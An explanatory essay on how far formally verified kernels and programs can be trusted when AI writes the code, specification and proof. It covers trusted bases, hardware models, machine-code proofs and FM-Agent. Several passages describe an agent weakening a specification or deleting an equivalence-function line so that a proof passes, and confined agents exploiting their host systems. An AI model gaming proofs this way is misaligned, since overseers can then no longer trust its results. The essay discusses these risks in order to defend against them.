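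Another defence is to use several checkers written by different people. The xv6 researchers have since ported their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, so a flaw peculiar to Rocq's checker could no longer explain by itself why the proof passed. These precautions require little effort and apply to every proof at once. If people take them, soundness is probably the least threatened by AI authorship of the five premises.

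### What Hyperkernel takes on trust

Nelson and colleagues list the trusted base of their proof. A mistake in any part of it could leave the kernel wrong although the proof succeeded:

| Trusted part | Example of a mistake and its effect |
|---|---|
| Both specifications | The kernel correctly does something that nobody wanted |
| The theorems, including the equivalence function | The verifier compares the wrong things |
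| Boot code | The kernel starts in a state that the proof excludes |
| Assembly code that saves and restores registers | A process resumes with wrong values in its registers |
| Formulas that stand for assembly code inside C functions | The processor keeps using a page-table entry that it should have discarded |
| The verifier | An instruction becomes the wrong formula |
| Z3 and Python | Z3 overlooks a counterexample |
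| LLVM, from LLVM IR down to machine code | The machine code differs from the verified code |
| Processor, memory and IOMMU | The hardware departs from its documentation |

The verifier examines the output of Clang and the LLVM IR optimiser, so neither is on the list. Nelson and colleagues wrote separate checkers for some of the unverified parts. The checkers raise confidence in the boot and assembly code but do not prove it correct.

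A processor fault is equally likely whoever wrote the kernel. Much the same is true of faults in Z3, Python and LLVM, which many other projects use and test. The author's reliability matters for the specifications, the equivalence function, the boot and assembly code, and the formulas that stand for assembly. OSVBENCH keeps all of these fixed except the state-machine specification, but an agent that built a kernel from scratch would write them all.

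The equivalence function needs as much attention as the specification. The refinement theorem applies only to pairs of an abstract state and memory contents that this function counts as corresponding. If the function counted no pair as corresponding, the theorem would hold for every kernel, because there would be no cases to check. Hyperkernel's boot-time test would not reveal this error, because it checks only the representation invariant.

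No expert would write such a function, but it is easy to leave out one line. If the function does not connect a process's count of open descriptors in memory with the count in the abstract state, code that never updates the count in memory would still pass, as long as no system call makes a decision based on it. An agent that kept failing to prove one system call might find that the proof succeeds once it deletes the line connecting the two counts.

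### Whether the model matches the machine

Hyperkernel's verifier needs few details of the processor, because the boot and assembly code that depends on them lies outside the proof. The xv6 proof includes that code, so its theorem needs a much fuller model of the machine. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* starts from RISC-V International's official model of a RISC-V processor core, written in Sail, a language for describing processors. The researchers modelled the rest of the machine themselves.

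The work uncovered a bug in the official model and another in the program that translates Sail into Lean. People tend to find a model bug that makes correct code look wrong, because the proof gets stuck and someone investigates. They are less likely to notice one that makes wrong code look right, because it makes the proof easier.

A model can also be accurate for some machines and not for others. On a computer with several processors, one might write a message into memory and then set a flag to show that the message is ready. In the xv6 model, writes reach the other processors in order, so the flag never becomes visible before the message. The RISC-V standard also permits processors on which the flag can become visible first, unless the code includes an instruction that prevents this. A kernel that lacked the instruction where it was needed could fail on such a processor, even though the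 theorem is true of the model.

Whether a checked proof deserves trust does not depend on who wrote it. AI authorship makes the proof's assumptions about hardware less trustworthy only if an agent also writes or adjusts the hardware model, because assuming that devices never misbehave, for example, would make many proofs shorter. But people can test a hardware model without reading any proof, by running the same programs on the model and on real processors and comparing the results. It is much harder to test whether a specification captures what people intended, because there is no device to compare it with.

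### Proofs about machine code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows that a running program can include code that its correctness theorem does not cover. Its author fuzzed a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean and found a buffer overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run, so the theorem about zlib was still true.

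A proof about the finished machine code closes this gap, because the compiler's output and any supporting code are all among the bytes that it describes. The xv6 theorem is about the kernel file and disk image that come out of an ordinary build. If the C compiler had a bug that changed the kernel's behaviour, the proof would have to deal with the changed behaviour. Leip's October 2026 announcement describes the same approach for ordinary Linux programs on x86 processors. The three projects draw the line between proof and trust in different places:

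| | Hyperkernel | xv6 | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the theorem | LLVM IR of the 50 trap handlers | The compiled kernel and user programs | One compiled program |
| Compiler | Trusted below LLVM IR | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Start-up and assembly code | Trusted | In the proof | In the proof |
| What decides | The verifier and Z3 | Rocq's checker | Lean's checker |
| Model of the machine | The meaning of LLVM IR, plus correct hardware | RISC-V cores, memory and devices | x86 instructions and a Linux process |
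| Operating-system kernel | The subject of the proof | Part of the subject | Trusted to behave as modelled |

Zellic and V12 began in mid-September and published their first proof on October 30. The program is linked with glibc, the C library of most Linux systems, which runs a lot of code before a program's own code starts. Leip estimates that a simple C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching `main` as one built for RISC-V with the smaller library musl. Part of the difference comes from optimised assembly. The function that compares two strings has 14 instructions and four jumps in the RISC-V version, compared with 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor.

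Verifying machine code makes the proofs longer but simplifies what people must trust. They no longer need to trust the compiler or a mathematical account of C, and one model of the processor works for programs from every language and compiler. They must still trust Lean's checker, the model of how a program executes, and the statement about the particular program. Leip points out that the checker and the model are one-time efforts that many proofs can share. Only the statements need review for each program, and they are much shorter than the proofs.

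The published theorem also has conditions that readers should check before relying on it. It assumes the same processor model as the machine on which the researchers developed it. It also assumes that the kernel never refuses certain memory requests and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Every run that reaches `main` must end in a specified way, but the theorem also allows a crash or a standstill during start-up, with limits on what the program may do, such as what it may print.

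A proof about machine code doesn't rely on the compiler, but it still assumes that nothing interferes with the program. That assumption depends on the kernel keeping programs apart. Copy Fail let an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copy of a program file. The processor might then run different bytes from those in the theorem, so a program with a perfect proof would have been as exposed as any other.

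### One author for code, specification and proof

AI authorship casts far more doubt on whether the specification describes what people want than on the other premises. When a model writes the code, the specification and the proof, the proof shows that the code meets the specification. If the model misunderstood the task, the code and specification can contain the same mistake and the proof can still be valid.

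Some invented numbers show how much depends on separate authorship. Suppose that an author misreads one description in ten, always in the same way. In one arrangement, two authors read each description independently, one writing the code and the other the specification. In the other, a single reading of the description shapes both. Out of 100 system calls, one would then expect:

| Outcome | Independent authors | One reading for both |
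|---|---|---|
| Both right, and the proof succeeds | 81 | 90 |
| One wrong, and the verifier finds a counterexample | 18 | 0 |
| Both wrong, and the proof succeeds | 1 | 10 |

All 100 proofs succeed with the single reading, compared with 82 under the other arrangement. Anyone who judged the two by their success rates would therefore choose the single reading, even though it lets ten times as many errors through.

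Real authors are never fully independent. Hyperkernel's code and specification, for example, had mistakes in common. If the description omits a rule, neither author is likely to supply it, and even different models have learned from much the same texts. Using separate authors therefore moves a project from the right-hand column towards the left, but nobody has measured how far for kernels.

An agent can make mistakes through misunderstanding. If it is rewarded for accepted proofs, it also has an incentive to weaken the specification, add an assumption or strip down the code, and it can do any of these without intending to deceive.

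A practical defence is for people to settle the top-level statement first and keep it in a file that the agent cannot edit. The equivalence function and the hardware model should be protected in the same way. The agent may write any code, lemmas and intermediate specifications, and at the end a separate program confirms that the theorem the agent proved is the one in the file. This handles pressure to cheat quite well, but people remain responsible for the top-level statement, which they may have misunderstood.

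They may also leave the model to translate their intention into formal language, which creates a smaller version of the same problem. Novaknown reports that OpenAI released 290 machine-checked files for its AI-written mathematics papers, and that about 38 of them, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. The checker could not detect this because it did not compare the files with the papers. A reader could detect it only because each paper also stated its claim in ordinary mathematical language. A kernel specification has a comparable safeguard only if somebody has separately written down what the kernel is for.

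Human ownership of the specification matters most when the software is meant to confine AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends proving security properties partly because agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, and may act in ways that people cannot fully monitor. A kernel is an obvious candidate for such a proof. If the confined agent had also chosen what "confined" means, the proof would protect much less than it seemed to.

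### Hoare-style reasoning without a checker

Some systems resemble formal verification but have no checker at the end. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that is structured like a proof but leaves most of the reasoning to language models. The system is also one of the more serious attempts to stop specifications from copying the bugs in the code.

Their main example comes from CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic produced with Claude Code. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word whose initial letter is not on a list of 16. The list omits `n`, so the function wrongly rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function alone, it included the 16-letter rule, so the faulty code met the specification.

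FM-Agent avoids this by basing the specification on what the function's callers need. The part of the compiler that calls this function needs it to recognise every reserved word of C, from the 1989 standard to the 2023 one. A specification based on that need has no rule about initial letters, so the fault shows up as a mismatch between the code and the specification. FM-Agent works from the top of the program down so that it specifies each function before the functions it calls.

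The specifications are in English. A model starts with what must be true before a function runs, works out what is true after each block of code, and compares the result with the specification. If they don't match, it flags a possible bug and writes a test for the whole program. For the keyword function, the test was a four-line C program that uses `nullptr`. FM-Agent runs the test and reports the bug only if it appears within ten attempts.

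The checks that do not depend on a model's judgement are few:

| Stage | What a language model does | What a program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writes it from the callers, the code and background documents | Nothing |
| Reasoning | Works out the effect of each block of code | Sometimes a formula, with an SMT solver |
| Confirmation | Writes a test | The result of running the test |

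FM-Agent uses the solver only if the model can translate a condition into an exact formula. If the translation contains undefined terms for vague ideas, FM-Agent returns to reasoning in English. Otherwise, the solver gives an exact answer about the formula, but a model wrote that formula and nothing has checked it.

The tests provide the strongest evidence. For a compiler, FM-Agent can compile the same program with GCC, a long-established compiler, and compare the results. For a database, it compares the answers with those of another database. If no reference exists, it compares the results with the specification, which a model also wrote.

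Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that coding agents had written. It took at most two days per system and found 522 new bugs, although the developers had already tested these systems in several ways. It is therefore an impressive way to find bugs, and it works at a scale that few proofs have reached. But when it finds nothing wrong with a function, that only means that a model detected no problem.

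The researchers support the reasoning stage with an experiment in which Claude Code correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. Each case used specific inputs, which is easier than reasoning about all possible inputs. Even at that rate, an argument of fifty independent steps would be free of error only about half the time. Without a proof checker, a reader has to rely on the author at every step, whereas a checker rejects the argument if any step is wrong.

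One of FM-Agent's rules shows why a checker is useful even to careful people. To combine the expectations of several callers, Ding and colleagues join the starting conditions with "or" and the required results with "and". Suppose a function adds 1 to its argument. One caller passes 1 and expects 2, and another passes 5 and expects 6. Under the combined rule, the result for an argument of 1 or 5 must be both 2 and 6, which is impossible. A correct rule would tie each result to its own starting condition. Ding and colleagues present their formula as only the basic idea, and a model does the combining in English, so FM-Agent may well avoid the error in practice, but nothing in the system guarantees that it will.

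FM-Agent's method would be hard to apply to system calls. Their callers are user programs, which are outside the kernel and possibly hostile. Within the kernel, a system call is an entry point, and for entry points FM-Agent relies on background documents and the code itself. A program that closes its own files also doesn't depend on the rule that other programs may not close them, so the rule could not be inferred from its code. FM-Agent would therefore lack the part that resists copied bugs where permission checks are most important. FM-Agent also does not handle concurrent code.

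### How much is left for people to review

Keles describes himself as very optimistic about formal verification and grants that proofs need no review, but he objects that the definitions, the models and the checker are hard to review. Because a theorem covers all cases, a mistake in any of these can invalidate the whole claim. A test that exposes a bug concerns only one case, and a person can look at the bug report and see that it is right. Keles therefore has more confidence in someone who reports a bug than in someone who reports a proof.

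The comparison favours testing because it sets a failed test against a successful proof. A failed proof also tends to produce something people can inspect, such as Z3's counterexample for `dup`. A passing test suite is no easier to interpret than a theorem, and it covers less. But Keles is right that some results are easier for readers to check than others. Nearly any programmer can confirm that file 1 ends up with the wrong reference count, while very few can confirm that a specification is complete.

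He considers proofs about machine code a real improvement but thinks they solve only a small part of the problem. In Anthropic's work with Theorem, people still have to trust a model of the processor and a model of how Linux treats a process. He calls this trusted surface "still huge". Leip agrees on what has to be trusted but is much less worried, since many projects can share one model and examine it together. Both can be right, because the burden of a shared model gets smaller for each proof as more proofs use it, but an error in the model affects all of them.

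Keles's strongest point is that expert review cannot keep up with the growing number of proofs. When people heard that seL4 was formally verified, they assumed that the theorem was worth proving, because years of a researcher's work and reputation depended on it. Reviewers examined the theorem and other groups built on the system, yet bugs still turned up in such projects. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of software by ten and that of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. The effort of writing a proof used to be indirect evidence that someone had thought about the statement, and that evidence disappears when proofs take little effort.

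*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is one formal-methods specialist's account of research and engineering with many AI agents, in which a proof checker examined every mathematical claim. The paper concludes that agents work so fast that their output is usable only if it is verified, so verification is no longer just an extra burden. With a proof checker, people need to review only the statements being proved, instead of having to review or trust everything the agents produce.

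This is a strong argument for checking AI-written work by machine wherever possible, since the alternative is usually unchecked AI-written work rather than careful human work. It is weaker evidence that the results would deserve trust if other researchers produced them. The author is an expert in judging formal statements, the one task the checker leaves to people, and does not claim that other researchers would have the same experience.

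The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will read and understand the statements. The answer probably depends on the kind of software. Keles compares a program to a car. Engineers can define an engine's task exactly, whereas a good seat depends on taste and comfort. He likens databases to the engine and user interfaces to the seat, and expects little from proofs about user interfaces. A kernel is closer to the engine, because most of its duties, such as keeping one process out of another's memory, have exact definitions that people can learn to read.

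Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". For Hyperkernel, the claim might be that, on one processor with interrupts off, and given correct hardware and tools, each of the 50 trap handlers takes the kernel from any state that satisfies the representation invariant to the state that the state-machine specification prescribes. A second sentence would have to cover the general properties, but a reader can already see from this one what to check if a language model wrote the specification.
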